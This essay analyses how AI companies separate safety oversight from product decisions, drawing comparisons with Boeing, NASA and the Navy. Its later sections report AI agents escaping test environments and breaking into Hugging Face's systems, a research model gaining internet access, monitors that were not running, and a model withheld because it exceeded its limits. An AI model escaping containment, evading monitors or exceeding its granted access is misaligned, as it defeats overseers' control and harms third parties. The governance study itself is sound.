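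In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual representatives and forbade company supervisors to interfere with them. An expert panel ordered by Congress found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives in a way that reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

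In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September, it proposed fines of $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that after a representative found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, an employee pressed the representative to sign it off so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Later in September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

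### The limits of accident reports

Investigators start from a failure and look for its causes, which makes it hard to tell how common the same conditions are where nothing went wrong. Let *a* be the share of accidents that happen under dependent overseers, and *g* the share of all similar activity that takes place under them. The accident rate under dependent overseers, divided by the rate under independent ones, is

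[*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*g* / (1 − *g*)].

Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten accidents happen under dependent overseers. If half of all activity takes place under such overseers, the accident rate under them is nine times the rate under independent ones. If the share is nine-tenths, the rates are equal. Accident reports provide some information about the share of accidents that happen under dependent overseers, but almost none about the share of activity. The comparison between NASA and the Navy does not solve this, because the investigators chose organisations they already knew had good records.

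Investigators also know the outcome when they judge earlier decisions. The foam stands out among NASA's thousands of waivers and reported problems after the Columbia accident, but managers at the time knew that debris had hit the shuttle on every flight and that it had always survived. The investigators tried to see the foam as NASA's staff had seen it then. However, they could hardly judge how many other worries NASA had correctly dismissed, and the shuttle would never have flown if an authority had grounded the fleet for each of them.

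Accident reports leave out cases in which an overseer wrongly refused approval, because no commission investigates a launch that an overcautious official needlessly delayed for six months. A commission's recommendation for more independent oversight may well be right, but it is based only on cases of wrongful approval.

Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* points out that an absence of accidents does not prove that an operation is safe. It is especially weak evidence when the activity is rare. The shuttle had two fatal accidents in 113 flights, with 87 successful flights between them. If the risk had been 2 in 113 on every flight, the chance of 87 successes in a row would still have been about 21 per cent ((111/113)⁸⁷), so those flights were very weak evidence that NASA had fixed its oversight after Challenger.

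Near misses could provide more evidence than accidents because they are much more common. NASA's managers took one near miss, the foam strike of October 2002, as a sign that the shuttle could tolerate foam. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of unexpected events the "normalization of deviance". NASA's database of problems included a foam strike on the shuttle's heat shield only if managers had classed it as an anomaly, so managers under schedule pressure influenced what later reviewers could count. An AI company that wants to learn from its incidents, including those that harmed nobody, has a similar reason to let someone outside the product team decide which ones to record.

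## How AI companies, laws and proposals divide safety and product authority

NASA's shuttle managers decided how strictly to apply their own safety rules. At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, the chief executive has similar power over new models, although a committee of directors can overrule him. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks and dates from April 2025, a release goes through these steps:

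1. Staff test the model and report on its abilities. If it may be able to cause or assist severe harm, they also report on the safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, reviews the reports. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
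4. The company's teams carry out the release.
5. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors, can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has little formal authority. The chief executive or his designate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". By Fama and Jensen's test, a group like this does not separate oversight from operation. But it does decide for itself whether a doubtful case falls under the framework. That power has some value, because at NASA the classification of foam strikes determined how closely anyone looked at them.

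### The committee that can say no

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the real check on the chief executive, and it has become more independent over time. When OpenAI (2024) set it up, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the directors leading it. OpenAI later adopted the committee's recommendation to make safety governance independent. In an update for the February 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until its concerns were resolved.

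In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. OpenAI's safety committee now belongs to the foundation's board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions that in effect let the committee approve or refuse the company's actions on safety, including releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance.

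Another concession matters more for people outside the company. When directors of OpenAI's business decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission, which is that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. They must therefore give full weight to harm to outsiders, which a shareholder test would not require. The duty is hard to enforce from outside, however, because OpenAI has not published how it decides which matters count as safety and security.

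The committee is also weaker than its powers suggest. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the business, so most of the overseers were partly responsible for the business they oversaw. Two recently appointed directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have any staff. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee may have full formal authority over a release while the people who built the model keep most of the real authority. The foundation also owns a stake in the business worth close to $200 billion, so it too loses if a delay hurts the business.

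Paul Christiano's appointment that month addresses some of these weaknesses. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the foundation's board and the committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is only a non-voting observer on the board of the business. This arrangement seems sensible because he can hear about plans early without voting on commercial decisions that he may later have to judge. The appointment also appears to meet a restructuring condition that a second director serve only on the foundation's board.

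Christiano is unlikely to be too lenient. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he has one vote on the committee, and although he is an expert, he does not have time to read thousands of test results. If OpenAI wants the committee to find problems its own staff have missed, hiring a few technical employees to work for it would probably help more than adding another distinguished director.

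### Safety staff inside research

Below board level, OpenAI has moved safety closer to research. After its head of safety systems left in the summer of 2026, Mia Glaese took over the safety department and became vice president of research and safety. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, chief research officer Mark Chen said the merger would involve safety engineers much earlier in decisions about models, products and launches.

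OpenAI's merger involves the usual trade between knowledge and independence. A safety engineer who joins a project in its first month learns things that no report would contain, and can change the design while it is still easy to change. But her superior is now also responsible for research results. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme does well with engineers responsible for safety, but it has no competitor trying to launch a reactor first. The merger makes the independence of the committee above it more important.

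OpenAI has also started to require checks before release. In November 2026, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review at each stage, from research through internal use to public release. Staff "may" take the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open what happens if they do not. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that the company should have structured safety documents before it continues any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough.

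A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. NASA's managers reversed that burden when they asked engineers to prove that Columbia's wing had been damaged. The benefit of a safety case depends on who reviews it. If the research team writes the case and a research executive accepts it, the company has better records but no separate overseer.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

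Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given more power to a single official. Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the responsible scaling officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release models, based on tests of their abilities and safeguards. The officer made the main judgements jointly with the chief executive and had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. The officer and chief executive also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

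An officer whose approval the company needs has much more power than an advisory group. But whether the post separates safety from product depends on who holds it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He was well informed, since few people knew the models better, but he was judging work that he helped to lead.

Anthropic's trust is further removed from product decisions. It can choose a majority of the directors, but it does not approve releases and can influence them only through the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, the trust gains nothing when its company becomes more valuable, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. But under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent,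 which gives the trustees a reason to hesitate before using their powers against the shareholders.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. But the change also shifts authority inside the company. Under the old pledge, a safety officer who wanted a pause needed to show only that a safeguard was missing. Now she may also have to persuade others that the company is far enough ahead, and the research and commercial staff will usually know more about that.

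### Four other companies

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI each published a framework for severe risks. The table describes the 2025 versions, but the companies revise their frameworks fairly often.

| Company | Who prepares the case | Who approves it or answers for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Research and safety staff write a response plan once a model nears a dangerous ability | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council |
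| Microsoft | Staff document the model's abilities and safeguards and make a recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, subject to internal audit and board oversight |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields | A leadership team |
| xAI | Staff test the model against set thresholds | A "risk owner" for each kind of risk |

In all four companies, the people who approve or answer for the risk are insiders. Google's councils come closest to a separate approver, although their independence depends on who sits on them. Microsoft adds later checks like those large companies already apply to their finances. Naming a risk owner makes it clear whom to blame, which reduces one of the problems Hamilton feared from shared power, but the owner may not have the power to stop a launch.

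### What the scoring of twelve frameworks found

The most systematic comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gives a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores.

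Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. On governance, which covers who decides and who checks, the median was 20 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. That 55-point gap above the median was wider than in any other category. The companies cannot easily blame it on unsolved scientific problems, because other industries already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit.

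Few of the twelve companies described an executive risk officer or internal audit. The median score for having a risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for a similar position, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a role close to it. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

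Many of their criteria match practices that experts supported in a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. Of the 51 respondents, 98 per cent agreed that leading AI companies should have outsiders audit their models. Respondents could agree without having to accept the delay an audit would cause, so the survey is better evidence of what experts considered reasonable than of whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

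The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may behave better or worse than its document. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. They based the criteria on a risk management framework whose development one of them had led, so companies lost marks for organising safety differently. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned the top score.

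A company with an excellent safety officer but only a two-page policy would score badly, while one with a weak safety office, like NASA's before the Columbia accident, could score well. I trust the findings about missing posts more than the company ranking, because it is fairly easy to check whether a document mentions an internal auditor.

### What the law requires, and what it only invites

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risks. Companies can voluntarily sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must supply the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets the code's criteria.

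The code specifies internal roles in more detail than American law does. It asks signatories to place oversight with the board or another independent body, and to make particular managers responsible for particular risks. The company also needs an internal auditor or equivalent, with outside assurance where appropriate. At least one senior executive must support and monitor the whole process, and must not also be in charge of research or product development. This is close to a legal requirement to separate safety authority from product authority. A vice president who runs both research and safety could not fill the monitoring role, though her company could give it to someone else.

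OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, makes the board of the company's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risks for EU purposes. Although this board is formally separate, a parent company ordinarily chooses its subsidiary's directors, and the board will depend on the parent for nearly everything it knows about a model. It would need its own advisers to do much more than ask questions.

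California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they handle models used only internally. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their framework. Because each company writes the promises that the state will enforce, it has a reason to promise little, whereas a scoring exercise rewards it for promising more.

The campaign Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* a watered-down version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The newer document largely covers models that OpenAI releases to others, and it says only that the company "may" seek the views of outside experts. Breaking it can lead to a fine under California's SB 53. OpenAI presents the two documents as complementary, with the older one going beyond what the law requires. Both descriptions can be true, but a safety officer who wants OpenAI to follow the stricter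 document cannot point to a Californian penalty for breaking it.

The Safety Advisory Group, several safety and security officials, the general counsel and the executives can all propose changes to the new document, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but this wording does not make clear whether either body can reject them.

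Illinois has gone beyond companies' own promises by requiring audits by law. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But the law lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Plants in Gujarat did the same, and their auditors invented readings. Illinois could reduce this problem by having someone recheck a sample of audits. Assigning auditors at random would be harder because so few firms are qualified.

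The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, also covers outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it has still had some effect. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI connects its new programme of outside assessors with the accord. However, a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which is when an overseer is most useful.

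### An internal audit

An internal auditor at an AI company would check afterwards whether staff had followed the safety procedures, and report to the board. For example, the auditor would check whether the Safety Advisory Group had received every test result before the release and whether the monitoring systems had been switched on. OpenAI has acknowledged that monitors of its models' reasoning did not run on the tests during which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. An auditor could have noticed that the monitors were not running without having a theory of dangerous AI.

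This probably has the smallest drawbacks of the common proposals. The shared-authority problem is minor because the auditor has no say in the decision, so the product head remains fully responsible for it. The information problem is moderate, since records of who approved what are easy to pass on, and an audit against known rules is unlikely to discourage initiative. The succession problem should be small, provided auditors can have a career without hoping for a job in the product team.

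The overseer's own incentives need more attention. If the chief executive sets the auditor's pay, the auditor has a reason to find small faults and miss large ones. The board's audit committee can set the pay instead. An auditor's main limits are that she arrives late and that she can report perfect compliance with a procedure that overlooks the real danger.

### A board for internal use

Most safety procedures concentrate on a model's release, but a committee that meets to approve a launch cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. A company can use a model for months before release to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI's own tests.

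One proposal is a standing board that decides which models may work inside the company, with what access and under what monitoring. The research team would propose a use and, once the board approved it, carry it out. A separate group would monitor the model and report to the board. The case for this is strong where a model can reach the internet, hold passwords or change the company's own safeguards, because the people who gain from faster research would otherwise decide how much freedom to give the model that speeds it up.

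Sharing authority is a much greater burden for internal decisions than for releases, though, because internal decisions are so frequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers ask to change a model's access 400 times a year and the board can examine 40 requests properly. It will either approve the other 360 without proper review or hold up most of the company's research. It would be better for the board to approve types of access in advance and review individually only the requests that fall outside them. Any member of the monitoring group could halt a model at once, and the board would decide later whether to resume.

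The harder problem is that the board would be approving access before anyone understood the risk, because a model's first internal users are often the first people to learn what it can do. The board could give each model little access at first and widen it as evidence builds up, much as a relay succession tests a new chief executive. But a capable model might behave well only while its access is narrow, so a good record would be weaker evidence than it is for a person.

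### A safety veto

A company could also give its head of safety a veto over releases. This removes the conflict of interest that remains when she only advises and the chief executive decides. A veto can delay releases and stop safe ones by mistake, but the worked example with the invented reviewer suggests that a good reviewer can still be worth having when an unsafe release is several times as bad as a wrongly stopped safe one.

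A subtler objection is that the veto changes who gets the job. A chief executive can hire a severe critic as an adviser without much risk, because he can ignore her. If the post comes with a veto, he has a reason to choose someone agreeable. The veto could therefore reduce actual criticism even though it increases formal separation.

Let *c* be the share of unsafe releases that the severe adviser would identify, and *f* the share of her warnings that the chief executive would follow. Let *v* be the share that the person appointed to the post with a veto would stop. The veto prevents more unsafe releases only if

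*v* > *f* × *c*.

If an adviser would identify 80 per cent of unsafe decisions and the chief executive would listen to her 60 per cent of the time, a veto holder must stop at least 48 per cent of those decisions for the company to be no less safe. A capable but pliable veto holder who stopped 40 per cent would leave the company less safe than the adviser would. However, the chief executive is likely to listen to the adviser less often when her warnings are most expensive to follow.

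The objection is about who appoints the veto holder, and it is much weaker if a committee of outside directors chooses her, sets her pay and alone can dismiss her. A long fixed term would also help, as it does for the director of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and the group has no veto. This arrangement is hard to justify whether or not one accepts the objection, because somebody else could safely choose the members of a group that cannot block anything.

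Another drawback of these protections is that someone the chief executive cannot remove may become timid or obstructive. The company could let the full board override a veto if it gives written reasons. The product side could then still get a good release approved, and the directors who overrode the veto could not later claim they were unaware of the danger.

### Outside evaluators in the building

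Every insider depends on the company for a salary. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation but has access to the company's staff and systems for weeks or months. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers worked under escort on computers that never left the building, and found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The result suggests that two outsiders can learn enough in three weeks to justify letting them in.

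On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The newsletter thezvi sets out the terms in detail:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study awaits agreement on its scope |
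| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether models do as people intend | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

None of the four can stop a release. They have some right to be informed and a limited power to audit afterwards. OpenAI still proposes, approves and carries out everything, and its own committee remains responsible for monitoring. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which thezvi regards as an evaluator's main job.

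The biggest weakness is the assessors' limited access to information. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team.

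The choice of interviewees affects whether an assessor learns of a serious problem. Suppose that 3 of 100 relevant employees know about one. An assessor who interviews 20 of the 100 at random has about a 49 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of those three. If the company picks the 20, it can reduce that chance to zero. It may do so unintentionally by offering its most senior and articulate people.

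According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request an official statement about things they have learned informally. Some limits are fair, because an evaluator who moves between rival laboratories could carry trade secrets from one to another, a kind of overseer's agency cost that corporate boards also face. But an escort and a company laptop already guard against most of that risk, so limiting which employees may speak does more to shield the company from surprises than to protect its secrets.

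More access would not give assessors all the information they lack. Researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones notes that these agents often missed details or were overconfident. Four months is much better, but an assessor who starts from nothing with each new model will still know less than the people who trained it.

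Publication terms have improved during the year. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public account. In the summer pilot, OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the published summary, and the researchers could not independently say what it had removed. Under the November terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing what employees have told it, unless it can establish the information independently, but it can report a refusal.

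The overseers' incentives have improved less. These are short pilots, and the company decides whether to invite an assessor back, so METR's second study and Transluce's planned return in early 2027 give both groups something to lose. thezvi also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire apparently did not want. The prospect of another invitation or an acquisition can lead an assessor to soften a conclusion even while sincerely trying to be fair.

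Careers create a similar pressure. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They mention that one of them had helped found Apollo and another had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI. Such moves give companies people who understand evaluation, and the three argue that safety depends on close work with outsiders. But a young evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company may hesitate to embarrass it. A waiting period between evaluating a company and joining it would help, but it would also make evaluation less attractive to talented people.

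Outside assessors could work on better terms without getting access to everything. In a trial that MINT Research describes, Google could not see an evaluator's test questions, so it could not train a model to pass them. A pooled fund could pay the assessors and choose which company each one visits, which would make the arrangement more like the reformed audits in Gujarat. The Safety and Security Committee could also receive the full report before anyone in the product or research departments could edit it. The committee can stop a release but apparently has no technical staff, so the report would give it technical findings from assessors who have no authority to act on them.

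## What happened when safety and product goals conflicted at AI companies

OpenAI's directors used the strongest power an overseer can have on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

A nonprofit board of six, including Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, controlled OpenAI at the time. The other four directors dismissed Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had almost no warning, and offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for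 the dismissal.

The directors had formal authority over the chief executive, but the employees and Microsoft had real authority because the employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Of the four directors, only Sutskever, a co-founder, had a financial stake in the company. The other three were therefore independent of its profits, but critics could say that they were gambling with other people's money, which is the usual complaint about an overseer's agency cost.

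The dismissal also caused a serious succession problem. Three people held the top job in five days because the board had no tested successor whom the staff would accept. In the relay succession that Vancil described, a board that dismisses a new chief executive can often turn to a predecessor who is still a director, but OpenAI's board had no such member.

It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode, but OpenAI published only a summary. The summary blamed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also said that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's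 conduct did not require his removal. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it about safety has an information problem even if it has no concerns about a particular product.

Dismissing a chief executive is so drastic that an overseer can rarely do it over a single release. The power to delay a release, which OpenAI's safety committee now has, is weaker but easier to use, because few employees would resign over a month's delay.

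### The departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. *Fortune* reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

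Altman replied that he agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI moved the team's work into its other research groups. On 28 May it announced its first Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards. TechRadar's *OpenAI announces new Safety and Security Committee* describes the committee as a response to criticism. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, OpenAI said in the same post that it had begun training its next frontier model. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, also left that October and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready.

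Nobody has said who decided how much computing power Leike's team received. Whoever it was, the loss came from too little separation, because the team depended on the operational side for the resources it needed. NASA's safety staff had the same problem when the shuttle programme paid for their services.

Departures are imperfect evidence of how well a company handles safety. People who think it does well have no reason to resign in public, and a researcher who loses an argument over resources may sincerely see the loss as a failure of the whole company. Former employees' silence was also imperfect evidence, because until May 2024 they could lose shares they had already earned under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the clause after journalists revealed it, and Altman said he was embarrassed by it.

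### Eight weeks of stopping and starting

Behind the pauses of 2026 were incidents in which AI agents got out of the environments meant to contain them, and Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, counts Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that reported some. At OpenAI the main decisions came in quick succession:

- On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
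- On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
- On 28 August it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the critical level and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.
- On 20 September it stopped training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.
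- On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor.
- On 1 October it resumed training, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI has not said who made any of these decisions. Under its framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides on releases, so one of them presumably cleared Astra. *Path to Astra* does not mention either of the two delays that the safety committee's chair says the committee has requested. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a separate overseer forced the stops or the executives running the company became worried themselves.

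A written rule probably mattered in August. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a model at the critical level, whether or not it plans a release. The company acted on this rule when it could not exclude the possibility that its model was at that level, so the uncertainty counted against continuing. Such a rule helps a weak overseer, who only needs to point out that evidence is missing.

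A company that writes its own safety rules can also change them. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework on 18 August, two weeks before it cleared Astra. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company said that the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The announced changes would cover more of a model's development, so they do not look like an attempt to get Astra through. Still, a safety officer would find it hard to hold a company to a standard that the company is revising.

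### What the August pause cost

OpenAI has given few figures for the costs. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks". The new security standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Many tasks stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and safety research had priority. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety.

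The only firm number is OpenAI's estimate that automated checks on what its models do while using tools add 20 per cent to the computing power used for the inference they monitor. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it in training.) Constantin calls this a fifth of the machine, which overstates it because the 20 per cent applies only to monitored inference. If monitored inference took a hypothetical 30 per cent of a company's computing power, monitoring would add 6 per cent to the total. If the company could not buy more capacity, it would have to cut the monitored work by a sixth, because work that used 100 units of computing power would now need 120.

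The company uses computing power for this monitoring so that people who did not run a task can find out what happened in it. This is one of the few information costs that anyone has measured. The monitoring also depends less on goodwill than the promise to Leike's team did, because a training run that requires monitoring cannot start until the monitoring works. A team that has to ask for computing power can go without it for years.

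The other drawbacks have little to do with separation. A two-week pause delays research equally whether the head of safety or the head of research orders it, and monitoring uses the same computing power under either. Separation adds only the stops that a well-informed single leader would not have ordered, the wait for a second approval, and the arguments. No company has reported any of these. The figures from 2026 therefore show that safeguards take substantial time and computing power, but they are not evidence against separate safety authority.

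OpenAI also made stopping the default when people are unsure whether an alert is real. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to halt the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible way to share authority in an emergency, because nobody has to win an argument before the activity stops. But research staff are among those who must stop their own work, and many false alarms would tempt them to dismiss alerts quickly.

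Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the monitors had not been running during the Hugging Face attack because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

### Clearing Astra

OpenAI based its case for release mainly on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July attack, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

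OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned wider access for defenders later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work. It expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

In the worked example with the invented reviewer, the only options were to release the model or block it. A release with restrictions reduces the harm from a mistake and keeps much of the revenue, so people with different priorities can agree on it more easily. Customers bear some of the burden, because the model refuses some of their harmless requests. This compromise also makes it harder to tell which side gave way, since the product launches with the restrictions the safety side wanted.

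OpenAI's decision on 28 August to restart the large training run looks weaker in hindsight. The company had strengthened its research environments and tested them by attacking them itself. But the research model got out only 23 days later, and further tests during the September pause found previously unknown flaws. At least one, in widely used software, dated from before February, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It must therefore have been there when OpenAI approved the restart.

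This does not show that commercial pressure corrupted the approval, because an independent overseer with the same test results could also have given it. Such an overseer might likewise have accepted the analysis of Columbia's wing. More independence would have helped only if it had led to harder tests in August. OpenAI also says that its September tests found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, so one safeguard may have worked while another failed.

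### The September pause and the withheld model

Publicity may have caused some of these stops. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to the company's incident report. The August pause came after the attack was public, when OpenAI would have faced heavy criticism for continuing.

The September pause fits this explanation less well. According to OpenAI, it began on 20 September, several days before the press reported it. That is some evidence that people inside the company could stop its most important work without waiting for a scandal. However, they knew that politicians and regulators were watching and that news of another incident would probably come out.

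GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case on record to a veto. The model had a planned release date, and the *Journal* reported that OpenAI shelved it because it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited it as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. OpenAI has not said who refused the release or what the refusal cost. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra cost less than holding back Astra would have, because OpenAI had only just started selling Astra and could continue to do so.

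Toner, who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, approved of the decision. She said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that there is no settled science for developing such systems safely, so each company improvises and weighs mixed evidence differently. This makes an overseer's work harder to judge, because a lenient approval can look the same as a reasonable one when experts have no agreed standard.

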